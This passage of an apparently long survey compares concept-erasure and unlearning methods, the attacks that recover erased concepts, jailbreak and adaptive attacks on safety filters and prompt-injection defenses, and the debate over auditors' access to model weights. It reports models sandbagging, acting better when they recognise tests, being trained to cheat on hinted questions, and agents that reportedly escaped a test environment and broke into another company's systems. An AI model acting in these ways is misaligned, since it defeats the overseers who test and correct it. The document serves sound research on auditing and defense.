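| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD, other weights | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
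| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

The methods that best resist the learned word also do the most harm to unrelated concepts. The original model's pictures of the test concepts pass the classifier about 78% of the time. Relative to that baseline, gradient ascent and STEREO remove roughly a third of the model's ability to draw concepts they weren't meant to erase.

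Dividing the learned-word column by the last column gives a rough check on whether this damage explains the low recovery rates. With UCE, the erased concept comes back 95% as often as an unrelated concept appears when named. The figure is 12% for STEREO, 10% for task vectors and 1% for gradient ascent. If gradient ascent had damaged all concepts equally and hidden nothing, the erased ones should appear in about half the pictures, not in 0.6%. So the training affected the erased concepts specifically. The damage may still have made the search less effective, because an optimizer needs sensible gradients from the model. Running the same search on the damaged model for a concept that nobody had erased would settle this.

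The 0.6% isn't an upper limit either, since UnlearnDiffAtk, which is limited to typed prompts, got 6.5% from the same models. Lu and colleagues also tried a method without an optimizer, which adds extra noise at each denoising step and keeps the best of 24 pictures. It averaged only 2.7% against gradient ascent and 1.1% against STEREO, but in individual cases it brought back a church after both searches had failed.

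Ordinary randomness was enough to bring back concepts suppressed by the avoidance methods. With a standard sampler that adds some noise at every step, the cross-attention version of ESD produced the erased concept 20.4% of the time. Changing the sampler is routine, so it is hard to call the concept removed.

The images a model produces in place of an erased concept also suggest whether training removed the concept or taught the model to avoid it. As erasure gets stronger, models trained with gradient ascent or task vectors tend to settle on one substitute, while those trained with ESD produce widely varying ones. This fits the proposed mechanisms, since if the concept is gone but the prompt still guides generation normally, the result should be the nearest remaining concept. Lu and colleagues concede that this test can mislead, because avoidance sometimes produces consistent substitutes too.

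### Unfinished and masked pictures

RECE looked strong against UnlearnDiffAtk, at 7.2%, but when the original model began the pictures, RECE's models turned 36.5% of them into the erased concept after 5 steps and 45.4% after 10. STEREO's rate rose from 3.2% to 21.2%. An unfinished picture already has some of its layout, so part of the concept comes from the original model. Gradient ascent serves as a partial control. Its models received the same kind of start and produced the concept in only 3.2% of cases after 10 steps, so the start alone doesn't force the result. STEREO seems to keep more of the concept than gradient ascent does, although STEREO had looked more thorough under UnlearnDiffAtk. Xiang and colleagues' search for starting noise also got past STEREO, which is consistent with this.

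Lu and colleagues also masked the center of a picture and had each erased model fill the gap. The classifier then recognized the concept in 61.7% of pictures for gradient ascent and in 63.8% to 69.1% for the other methods, against 77.7% for the original model. These rates are almost certainly inflated. The mask measures 225 by 225 pixels in a picture of 512 by 512, so it covers

$$\frac{225^2}{512^2} \approx 19\%$$

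of the area, and the classifier judged the whole picture. It could often have recognized a garbage truck from the visible 81%, whatever the model painted in the middle.

The researchers also scored the filled area separately with CLIP, a model that rates how well a picture matches a text. The original model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, task vectors 25.9, gradient ascent 24.8 and STEREO 22.7. Gradient ascent's score is close to the 24.3 it gets on whole pictures when prompted with the erased name, so its filled areas show no clear sign of the concept. Task vectors did fill in recognizable parts of *The Starry Night*, but a model that only continued the brushstrokes around the gap would produce something similar.

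### Training against the search

ESD's weakness is that its loss acts only on the erased name. An obvious remedy is to run a search during training and erase whatever prompt it finds. This makes training a game between two players:

$$\min_\theta\; \ell_{\text{erase}}(\theta, c^*) + \gamma\, \ell_{\text{keep}}(\theta) \qquad \text{where} \qquad c^* = \arg\min_{c'}\; \ell_{\text{search}}(\theta, c').$$

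The searcher looks for the prompt $c^*$ using the same objective as Prompting4Debugging. The developer then applies the erasure loss at $c^*$ instead of at the name, while $\ell_{\text{keep}}$ penalizes changes on unrelated material. The searcher repeats the search on the altered model, and the two continue to alternate.

*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) trains against a soft prompt that searches for ways to bring the erased concept back. It freezes Stable Diffusion's weights and trains small added modules, called erasers, after each cross-attention layer. Training against the soft prompt reduced the share of pictures showing an erased object under paraphrased prompts from 34.9% to 20.9%, while accuracy on other objects fell only from 77.4% to 76.2%. *Receler* also penalizes the erasers for acting outside the part of the picture linked to the erased name. With both the soft prompt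 and this penalty, the model drew erased objects 17.6% of the time and other objects 82.1% of the time, compared with 87.9% for each in the original model. Prompts from Prompting4Debugging brought back erased objects in 13.7% of cases, compared with 48.1% for ESD. Ring-A-Bell, which builds prompts from the difference between texts with and without the concept, brought back nudity in only 1.1% of cases but violence in 59.2%.

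Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) later tested Receler with a stronger search in *M-ErasureBench*. When they learned a new word on the erased model itself, the model produced erased objects 56.0% of the time, up from 15.0% with plain prompts. The rate for ESD and UCE rose above 90%. A word learned on ordinary Stable Diffusion worked on Receler only 12.4% of the time, so the search needed the erased model's own gradients. The rate reached 94.4% with noise computed backwards from a picture of the object, but such noise retains much of the picture.

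The other main attempt is AdvUnlearn, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024). Zhang, the lead author, also led the work on UnlearnDiffAtk. Their experiments on nudity show what is lost at each step. The last column measures how far the generated pictures, as a group, are from real ones, so lower is better.

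| Model | UnlearnDiffAtk success | Distance from real pictures (FID) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% | 16.7 |
| ESD | 73.2% | 18.2 |
| ESD trained against a search | 43.5% | 26.5 |
| The same, with a term that protects other prompts | 64.8% | 19.9 |
| The same, but training only the text encoder | 21.1% | 19.3 |

Training against the search damaged ordinary pictures, and protecting those pictures lost most of the robustness gained. Only training the text encoder instead of the image network improved both robustness and image quality, though the pictures still matched their prompts less well than the original model's (a CLIP score of 0.290, down from 0.311). The training is also slow. Each round runs 30 search steps and takes 79 seconds on one graphics card, so 1,000 rounds take about 22 hours. Using one search step per round cuts this to under three and a half hours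 but raises the attack success rate to 28.9%.

The method resisted UnlearnDiffAtk even better on other concepts. The attack succeeded on 2% of prompts for Van Gogh's style and 6% for churches, far below its rates against ESD. With a learned word, the rates were 28% and 36%, and they ranged from 24% to 48% across six concepts.

Receler and AdvUnlearn both leave the image network intact, with Receler adding erasers that amount to only 0.37% of the network's size. Both models can therefore certainly still draw the concept, yet a good search over typed prompts has a success rate of only 2% for Van Gogh. For this reason, the low rates for STEREO and gradient ascent in Lu and colleagues' tests can't establish removal on their own. The evidence is stronger for gradient ascent because its rates also stay low when the model finishes a picture begun by the original model, a test that doesn't rely on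 the text encoder to supply the concept.

### Removing neurons and features

Another approach is to try to locate a concept in the network and remove it there. ConceptPrune zeroes individual neurons linked to the concept. SAeUron uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Many of these features correspond to something recognizable. SAeUron suppresses the concept's features while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged, so someone with the model's files can run it without the suppression.

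Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, try to move that suppression into the weights. Their method, ConceptACP, compares how active each feature $f$ is on prompts with the concept $c$ and on prompts without it:

$$s_f = \frac{\mu_c(f)}{\sum_{f'} \mu_c(f')} - \frac{\mu_{\neg c}(f)}{\sum_{f'} \mu_{\neg c}(f')},$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation. The method picks the cross-attention block that contains the highest-scoring feature, multiplies that feature by a negative number between −5 and −9, and scales other relevant features in proportion. The autoencoder converts the altered features back into activations, which become the training target for the block. After fine-tuning, the developer can discard the autoencoder.

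On SDXL-Turbo, a fast relative of Stable Diffusion, a classifier did not detect the erased concept in 69% of pictures made after erasure with ConceptACP, compared with 45% for ConceptPrune and 23% for SAeUron. These averages cover nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes, with four denoising steps per picture. Prompts from UnlearnDiffAtk produced the erased content in 12.9% of cases for ConceptACP, 8.3% for ConceptPrune and 25.0% for SAeUron.

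Those last figures come from a weak test. The same prompts produced the content in only 31.1% of cases on the untouched SDXL-Turbo, and Xiahou and colleagues note that such prompts transfer poorly between types of diffusion model. SAeUron reduced the prompts' success rate by only about a fifth from that baseline, and for parachutes the prompts succeeded more often than on the untouched model. A new search against each erased model would be much more informative.

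Xiahou and colleagues also offer internal evidence. They list the 20 most active features before and after erasure, and give a high score if the list changes for the erased concept and stays the same for everything else. An unchanged model scores 0.5, UCE scored 0.57, and ConceptACP scored 0.90. But ConceptACP trains the model to change exactly these features, and they acknowledge that the score may favor such methods. The score also can't detect a concept that survives in some other form.

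### ConceptPrune and prompt searches on Flux

A direct search did bring back nudity suppressed by ConceptPrune on a different model. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) studied erasure on Flux, a newer family of image generators built on transformers, the architecture of most language models. After ConceptPrune, 10.1% of test prompts produced nudity without an attack and 64.2% did under UnlearnDiffAtk. The same attack raised the rate on unmodified Flux from 44.0% to 100%, so some of the increase comes from prompts that request nudity more forcefully. The recovery resembles that of memorized images after pruning with NeMo and Wanda.

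Jiang and colleagues state that attacks designed for Stable Diffusion perform poorly on Flux, and they explain some of these failures well. Stable Diffusion's text encoder places related words close together, so the direction that the Ring-A-Bell attack computes for nudity lies near "nude" and "naked". In T5, the encoder that Flux uses, the nearest words to that direction are "matter", "taking" and "according", so Ring-A-Bell achieved little on nudity in Flux.

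The paper's own results contradict the general claim, however. On seven erased versions of Flux, UnlearnDiffAtk produced nudity on 64% to 98% of prompts, and the paper's new attack, ReFlux, did so on 72% to 99%. Both attacks did badly on Van Gogh's style when judged by the classifier's first guess, with UnlearnDiffAtk succeeding 2% to 24% of the time and ReFlux 4% to 20%. The older attack's main problem was its speed. It took over 20 minutes per prompt, partly because a prompt in T5 has nearly 18 times as many numbers to optimize.

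ReFlux also answers a different question, because it changes the weights. It adds 3.57 megabytes of trainable parameters to the layers that process text and fine-tunes them for 200 steps. Part of its loss is ESD's erasure target with the sign reversed:

$$v_{\theta + \Delta\theta}(x_t, c, t) \leftarrow v_\theta(x_t, t) + \eta\,\big[v_\theta(x_t, c, t) - v_\theta(x_t, t)\big].$$

Here $v$ is the direction in which Flux moves a noisy picture at each step (its counterpart of a noise prediction), $\theta$ are the weights before the attack and $\Delta\theta$ are the added weights. The bracket is the effect that the concept's name still has on $v$, which the attack amplifies. If erasure had removed that effect completely, this term would have nothing to amplify. Another term trains on four to eight pictures generated from a prompt that includes the concept, so ReFlux may also teach the model a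 little. Because ReFlux is a form of model tampering, its success doesn't show that an input alone would have brought the content back.

### Keeping knowledge out of a language model

The most direct way to keep a language model from hiding knowledge is never to teach it that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes filtering the data used in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from text, to build tamper-resistant safeguards into models with public weights. Its stated threat is tampering with the model, not a search over prompts. If the filter removes all the relevant data, the trained model is the reference model in the definition of deletion, and anything an input search extracts from it must come from the optimizer or from what the model can infer.

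Training-data filters miss some material, which may be why Stable Diffusion 2.0 could still produce nudity. They also don't stop a capable model from reading and applying text that a user pastes into the prompt. Filtering has to happen before training, so a developer who discovers an unwanted ability afterwards would have to retrain the model from scratch.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) look for a way to get the effect of retraining from scratch with less compute. They first show that matching outputs is weak evidence that knowledge has been removed. They trained a model that knew the unwanted material to imitate an ideal "oracle" that had never seen it. A few steps of fine-tuning still brought the knowledge back, which showed that the imitation had changed the model's outputs but left the knowledge in its weights.

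Then they turned the procedure around. They trained a new model with random starting weights to imitate an unlearned one, a process called distillation, and the new model picked up the wanted behavior without the unwanted abilities. There is a simple reason to expect this. Let $A$ be the forgotten facts, $Y$ the old model's outputs during distillation, and $\theta_S$ the new model's weights. If the prompts contain nothing about $A$, the new model can learn about $A$ only through $Y$, so

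$$I(\theta_S; A) \le I(Y; A).$$

If the outputs used to train the new model reveal nothing about a fact, no search can recover that fact from the new model, whether it changes the input or the weights. This is a much stronger guarantee than a low attack success rate, which depends on how good the search is. The condition is hard to check, though, because a model's full list of token probabilities can reveal more than its top answer.

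Distilling into a blank model takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues' practical method, UNDO, starts from a copy of the unlearned model with noise partly mixed into its weights. The bound then becomes $I(\theta_S; A) \le I(Y, \tilde\theta; A)$, where $\tilde\theta$ are the noisy weights. These may still contain some of the old knowledge, and it takes experiments to find out whether they do. On the WMDP benchmark, UNDO made unlearning more robust to fine-tuning.

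GRAFT offers better evidence for language models, because Africa and Holmes ran a GCG input search on its models and recovered almost nothing.

### Durable suppression of misbehavior

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study a disposition rather than knowledge. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt contained a hint toward a wrong answer. They then compared ways of training the cheating out and measured how quickly it returned.

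PEARL, a method from He and colleagues, is based on the idea that ordinary training only teaches a model not to start misbehaving. Once cheating is rare, reinforcement learning has few examples of it to correct. So they save answers from the cheating model, cut them off at random points and make the model continue from there. One such answer includes "Wait, I just noticed the hint says the answer should be (E)". The model earns a reward if it still reaches the right answer. Each update mixes these bad starts with normal ones and compares continuations only with others from the same start, so that the easy cases don't outweigh the hard ones.

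The table shows that the hint turned a right answer into the planted wrong one 26.1% of the time before the researchers taught the model to cheat and 70.3% of the time afterwards.

| Training against cheating | Immediately | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 examples of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on honest answers | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
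| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

PEARL did better still on a model that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure computer code. Its rate of harmful answers stayed below 2% even after 18,000 more examples of such code, while the rate after ordinary fine-tuning climbed to 14.8%. But on the smaller Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning on honest answers held up better than PEARL against training on 2,000 examples of cheating.

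None of this counts as deletion by the retraining standard. A model that had never learned to cheat would follow the hint about 26% of the time, but the PEARL model follows it 2% of the time. The PEARL model also seems to relearn cheating more slowly than a fresh model learns it. Training on 2,000 examples, most of them with hints, brought the original cheating model to 70.3%, while 2,000 cheating examples brought the PEARL model to only 21.8%. The two training runs may differ in their settings, but a gap that large suggests that PEARL adds resistance on top of whatever it removes. That resistance may be more useful to a developer than deletion, but it also means that slow relearning doesn't prove a behavior is gone. He et al. measure durability by further fine-tuning. A search for prompts would test whether the cheating can still be brought out without teaching it again.

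## The case that auditors need the weights

Nearly all the searches described so far used a model's gradients, losses or activations, and outside auditors rarely get access to any of these. Casper and colleagues argue that an audit can't be rigorous without them. Their argument has five premises, some of which are stronger than others.

### The five premises

An auditor who sees only outputs learns about a model one prompt at a time, and there are far too many prompts. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the number of possible 20-token prompts is

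$$128{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{102}.$$

An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts and has to guess which ones matter. A finite set of queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out without further assumptions. Casper and colleagues add that ordinary test sets tend to miss jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusal training) and backdoors (behaviors tied to a hidden trigger). For example, Africa and Holmes hid reckless advice behind a deleted token, and 21 hand-written prompts barely moved the danger score. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. But the limited number of queries doesn't by itself favor access to the weights, because a gradient search also tries only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts.

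Gradients help a tester estimate which changes to a prompt will make the target more likely. A 20-token prompt has $20 \times 128{,}000 = 2.56$ million possible single-token swaps. One backward pass, as in GCG, estimates the effect of all of them, whereas a tester without gradients needs a separate run for each. A tester who sees only text is even worse off. If one prompt gives the target a probability of one in ten million and another gives it one in a hundred thousand, the second is much closer to success, but a hundred samples from each will probably not include the target.

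Casper and colleagues point out that many black-box attacks are indirect versions of white-box attacks. Some reuse prompts that a gradient search found on an open model, as Zou and colleagues did with GCG suffixes, and others estimate the gradient from a large number of queries. They concede that several gradient-free methods are competitive on language models, including evolutionary search, reinforcement learning and prompts written by people. But they argue that the two kinds of search find different failures. Black-box methods often produce readable sentences, while gradient searches are best at finding gibberish that no person would think to try. This difference is a reason to use both, though it matters less to an auditor who cares only about what ordinary users type.

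With access to activations, the auditor can also skip the prompt and search the model's internal states. Let $h(x)$ be the state that prompt $x$ produces at some layer, $g$ the rest of the model, and $H$ a set that contains every such state. Then

$$g(h)\ \text{harmless for all}\ h \in H \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; g(h(x))\ \text{harmless for all prompts}\ x.$$

This is why Casper and colleagues say that robustness to attacks on internal states supports a stronger assurance than robustness to prompts. Their logic is sound, but nobody can check every state in $H$, just as nobody can check every prompt. Robustness to prompts also does not imply robustness to attacks on internal states, because a harmful state in $H$ may be one that no prompt can produce.

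The third premise is that activations can show a cause that outputs conceal. Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's opinions. An auditor with outputs alone can only collect replies to conservatives and liberals and compare them. With the activations, the auditor can train a classifier to tell which kind of user the model is talking to. Let $U$ be the user's politics, $A$ all the activations at one layer, and $Y$ the next token of the reply. The politics can affect the token only through the activations, so

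$$I(U; Y) \le I(U; A).$$

If the activations contain no information about the user's politics, the model can't pander to them. But a test for this information will seldom rule out pandering, because a model that has just read "I'm a conservative" can hardly avoid representing it. Finding the information also doesn't show that the model uses it, and a classifier that finds nothing may be too weak. When Łucki and colleagues read answers from the intermediate layers of the RMU model, their accuracy was barely above chance, though the model retained most of the knowledge. Casper and colleagues themselves call these methods imperfect.

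When a service withholds an answer, auditors often can't tell from the output whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the question or the reply. This limits black-box audits, but auditors don't need the weights to solve the problem. A developer can let them switch the filters off or query a version of the model without refusal training, and Charnock and colleagues classify both as black-box access.

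The fourth premise concerns fine-tuning, which tests what someone could restore by training the model further. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a language model's safety training. How much this matters depends on who can fine-tune the model. Stable Diffusion's weights leaked, Meta released those of Llama 2, and OpenAI sold fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 through its API, so a fine-tuning test of these models imitates something users can do. If a developer keeps the weights private and doesn't offer fine-tuning, the test shows what someone could do with the model after stealing it.

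The last premise concerns training records, part of what Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access: data, code, documentation and internal test results. Knowing what the developer has already tested lets an auditor test something else, and having the developer's fine-tuning code can save weeks of work. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers disclose how much dual-use material (useful for both harmless and dangerous purposes) got past their data filters, so that auditors know which abilities to look for. For suppressed behavior, the most valuable record may be a copy of the model from before the suppression. Prompting4Debugging and the prefix search on RMU both used such a copy as a guide.

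### More failures, cheaper failures and necessity

One of the two conclusions in Casper and colleagues' paper is that white-box access and training records "allow for substantially more scrutiny than black-box access alone". They also call such access necessary for rigor, which is a much stronger claim. People who debate access often treat three claims as one, although each needs different evidence.

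An auditor with the weights can still run every black-box test, so almost by definition they will find more failures than an auditor without them. How many more is an open question, but the difference was large for the unlearning method RMU. Typographical changes undid almost all of the unlearning, but only when the words to change were chosen using the model's activations.

In other cases, access to the weights mainly made failures easier to find. Repeated sampling brought back nearly as many Harry Potter facts as the best soft prompt, and random tokens produced much of UnlearnDiffAtk's gain on nudity. If all cases were like these, a developer could reasonably offer auditors more queries and computing power and keep the weights private.

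Auditors need the weights only if no number of queries would do instead. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, offer a way to tell whether access is necessary or only reduces the number of queries needed. They train a small neural network to carry out an audit and vary how many layers of the audited model it sees, how many queries it gets, and how large it is. Then they look for combinations that give the same accuracy. If an auditor with little access and many queries does as well as one with deep access and few queries, access and queries are interchangeable. If extra queries don't help an auditor with little access, they can't make up for the missing access.

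How much access mattered depended on the task. When the auditor estimated how far the average predictions of small classifiers differed between two groups of people, queries and computing power mattered more than access. Access was decisive when the auditor had to notice that a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. For detecting lies in the replies of four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, opening one hidden layer to the auditor made a crucial difference, but opening more did not. Deeper access did not always help with kinds of lies that the auditor had not trained on.

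None of these tasks is a search for suppressed behavior, and the classifiers had only five input features. Goyal and colleagues note that their results are lower bounds, because a better method might do more with the same resources. Such an experiment can therefore show that the methods tried so far need access, but not that every method would.

### Which safety claims need the weights

Whether an auditor needs access to the weights depends on what the auditor wants to assert. Outputs are enough to support "Users of this service did not obtain X in our tests", provided that the auditor tested the service the public uses, because this claim only describes a list of prompts and replies. "This model does not know X" covers every possible input and, read strictly, the model's behavior after small changes to its weights. A few correct answers that nobody could guess would refute this second claim,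 but outputs can barely support it.

The table gives the least access that could support each of several claims.

| Safety claim | Access |
|---|---|
| Users of this service did not obtain X in our tests | Outputs of the deployed service |
| The model itself refuses, without help from filters | Outputs with the filters switched off |
| A gradient search of a stated size found no prompt that produces X | Gradients |
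| Someone who steals the weights could not cheaply restore X | Permission to fine-tune |
| This model does not know X | Activations, gradients and fine-tuning, and preferably training records |
| Training never rewarded X | Training records |

Even with full access, an auditor can't prove the fifth claim. Barez and colleagues write that existing checks on unlearning give only probabilistic guarantees, and that a model may rebuild removed knowledge from harmless facts it has kept. Reliable records showing that the training data never contained the material would support the claim better than a failed search does, and would depend less on the weights. The auditor would still have to confirm that the records belong to this model and test what the model can infer without the material.

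*Frontier AI Auditing* also matches conclusions to access, with four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks with the model's outputs, output probabilities and several versions of the system. They might conclude that they found no evidence it can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The paper warns that such an audit misses abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out, which fairly describes what RMU left behind. The second level takes months and adds some access to internals. Full white-box access starts at the third level, along with continuous monitoring over several years. At that level, the auditor could state that the developer has carried out no large undisclosed training runs.

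Casper and colleagues also conclude that readers can't interpret an audit unless they know what access the auditors had and which methods they used. The RMU model's score on hazardous biology, for example, ranged from 29.9% to 64.7% depending on the method. An auditor could truthfully publish either number, and a reader who saw only the lower one would think that unlearning had worked. This recommendation holds whether or not auditors need the weights, and it places little burden on developers.

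### Later calls for deeper access

Government testers have come to a similar view through their work on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, one team trained models to hide abilities and another tried to identify those models. Black-box methods mostly failed, and the institute concluded that the promising methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often get. The promising methods were also fragile. According to Jordan and Joseph, two of the researchers, the second team classified one model in five correctly at first and two in five once it could fine-tune the models.

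Proposals from January 2026 asked for white-box access only in some cases. Charnock and colleagues reserve it for models with a sudden jump in abilities, releases that depend on the test results, and cases where technical safeguards can protect the developer's secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends its lowest level, at an estimated cost of $300,000 to $600,000, for all frontier developers. It recommends its second level, estimated at $1 million or more, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and considers the third not yet feasible.

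Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, makes the strongest case that auditors need the weights. It concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize a test and behave better during it. More queries don't solve this problem if the model recognizes all of them as tests. In an experiment on OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert misbehavior rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers removed the passages of its reasoning that speculated about being tested. When Anthropic probed the activations of its model Claude Mythos Preview, it found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words.

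Apollo Research makes three requests:

- Outside evaluators should get the model's raw reasoning, its activations, permission to fine-tune, and versions with fewer safeguards.
- If a developer suppresses evaluation awareness in its own tests by altering activations, outsiders should be able to do the same.
- Outsiders should get whatever access internal evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

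The first request does not include gradients. Charnock and colleagues class raw reasoning and versions without safety training as black-box access, and fine-tuning on the auditor's own data and viewing activations as grey-box. The request is therefore for less access than the title suggests. The o3 experiment required editing the model's written reasoning, which a developer could allow without exposing any weights. Apollo also has a stake in this, since its business is testing models for AI companies.

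By September 2026, calls for access to the model had expanded to include access to the company. Earlier that year, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact their report. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development, and asks for the same access that employees have. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, whose authors include Charnock and Casper, asks for continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least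 every quarter.

These proposals depend on the fifth premise more than on the other four. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make about models that might subvert its control. The first is that training gave the model no incentive to do so, and the third is that the model never attempted it while in use inside the company. Both are about past events, so an auditor can't establish either from the weights and would need training records and logs.

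The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged employee-level access in September. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo, but Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall short of the pledge.

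## The case that auditors can work from outputs

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur argue that a meaningful audit requires at least black-box access, which lets the auditor query the trained model. They ask which kind of access tells an auditor most about the system that people will use, whereas calls for employee-level access assume that the most important evidence lies inside the company. They compare four things a developer could disclose: the training data, the training procedure, the model's structure without its weights, and the trained model itself. The first three allow little more than sanity checks, because the same data and procedure can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. Only the trained model shows how the system behaves. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, whereas an auditor with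 the weights could also inspect every part.

They see four advantages in black-box access. It reveals the least about trade secrets and private data. It lets auditors try situations that have not yet come up. The same audit still works after the developer changes the model's architecture. And an AI system can answer thousands of queries cheaply, whereas testing a company's human recruiters would take many hours of their time.

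Cen and Alur don't claim that outputs are enough for every audit, since outputs can't show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, and the law often considers intent when assigning blame. To fill the gaps, they suggest using output probabilities or related open models. They think access to the whole training pipeline is often unnecessary, because an audit meant for many systems can't be tailored to each one.

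### Testing the system that users meet

A commercial model usually runs with a system prompt and with filters on its inputs and outputs. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe the work of Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's products to find weaknesses. They warn that attacks developed on a bare model may fail on the finished product, and that testers who ignore the other components will miss weaknesses there. One of their eight lessons is "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". In their experience, simple techniques often work at least as well as gradient methods, and real attackers are more likely to try them. This is the judgment of one experienced team, and the paper gives no success rates for the two approaches.

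Filters can have a very large effect. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven safeguards against the same fluent attacker and reports that attacks succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard and 3% of the time behind one guard model. Five of the other six safeguards made no clear difference. An auditor who tested only the weights would report a rate near 74% for all of these systems.

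Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, ran ten kinds of jailbreak on 417 harmful requests and found that at least one filter could detect nearly every kind. On the open model Mistral-7B, one method got harmful answers to 98% of requests when there was no filter. Averaged over the filters, only 18% of its attempts passed both the input and output checks.

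But those attackers had not adapted their prompts to the filters. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) gave an automated search each filter's verdict and confidence score after every attempt. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of four filters and 71% of the time against the fourth. One of the three was PromptGuard, which had caught almost everything in Xin and colleagues' tests, though those tests used a different kind of attack. A test of the full system is therefore realistic only if the tester adapts to the filters as an attacker would.

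Auditors also have to grade the outputs, usually with another AI model. In the study of layered safeguards, the grading model refused to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, mostly ones where the attack had worked. Counting those refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rates by 7 to 9 percentage points.

### One test for many systems

An audit based on outputs can cover systems that have nothing in common internally. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) applied one set of jailbreak techniques to many systems and compared the results with those for plain requests. With the jailbreaks, the share of unsafe responses rose from 5.2% to 14.8% for child sexual exploitation but fell from 20.3% to 17.7% for sexual content. A fixed set of techniques can make some requests less likely to draw an unsafe response, which is a reason to let testers adapt their techniques.

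The same method also suits repeated testing. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI model of the same name trained to find prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. The team ran the same test on successive OpenAI models from GPT-5.3 onward. The attacks' success rate fell over time and was below 4% for GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The team notes that these rates overstate the danger from real attackers because the tests left out OpenAI's system-level safeguards.

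Cen and Alur overstate the reliability of black-box audits when they write that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to behavior in practice, because a developer that recognizes an auditor's queries can treat them differently. Goyal and colleagues, including Cen, tested whether an auditor could detect swapped responses. The auditor's score was the chance that a manipulated response looks more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing earns 0.5. An auditor who saw only the model's predictions scored about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries. The models in that test were classifiers that gave yes-or-no predictions, and a chatbot's long replies would give an auditor more to work with.

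One remedy is for auditors to test through ordinary customer accounts without telling the developer. Only audits based on outputs can work this way, since an auditor who asks for the weights has to reveal the audit. Secrecy doesn't help if the model itself detects that the queries are tests.

For other tasks, more queries can make up for much of the missing access. Goyal and colleagues trained auditors to detect lies by language models. Auditors given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, close to the 0.92 of those given 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. Auditors given 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.98. On kinds of lies they had not trained on, even auditors with the most data and all the layers offered averaged only 0.67.

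### Search without gradients

A tester without gradients can still improve a prompt step by step. In evolutionary search, a language model writes variations of a prompt, the tester runs them all, and the best become the starting point for the next round. Reinforcement learning, which ReLAPSe used on image models, trains the attacking model itself. People can also refine prompts by trial and error. All three methods need a score for each attempt, and a score that shows partial progress helps much more than one that records only success or failure.

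Nasr and colleagues used these methods and gradient search to attack 12 published defenses, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore prompt injections, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time, while evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning had a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to stop harmful answers.

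They report results for both kinds of search against a defense called RPO, which adds a protective prompt. Gradient search succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%, a difference too small to matter. For the other defenses, they chose the method they expected to work best. Even so, they call gradient methods for text "still unreliable" and recommend searching directly in text.

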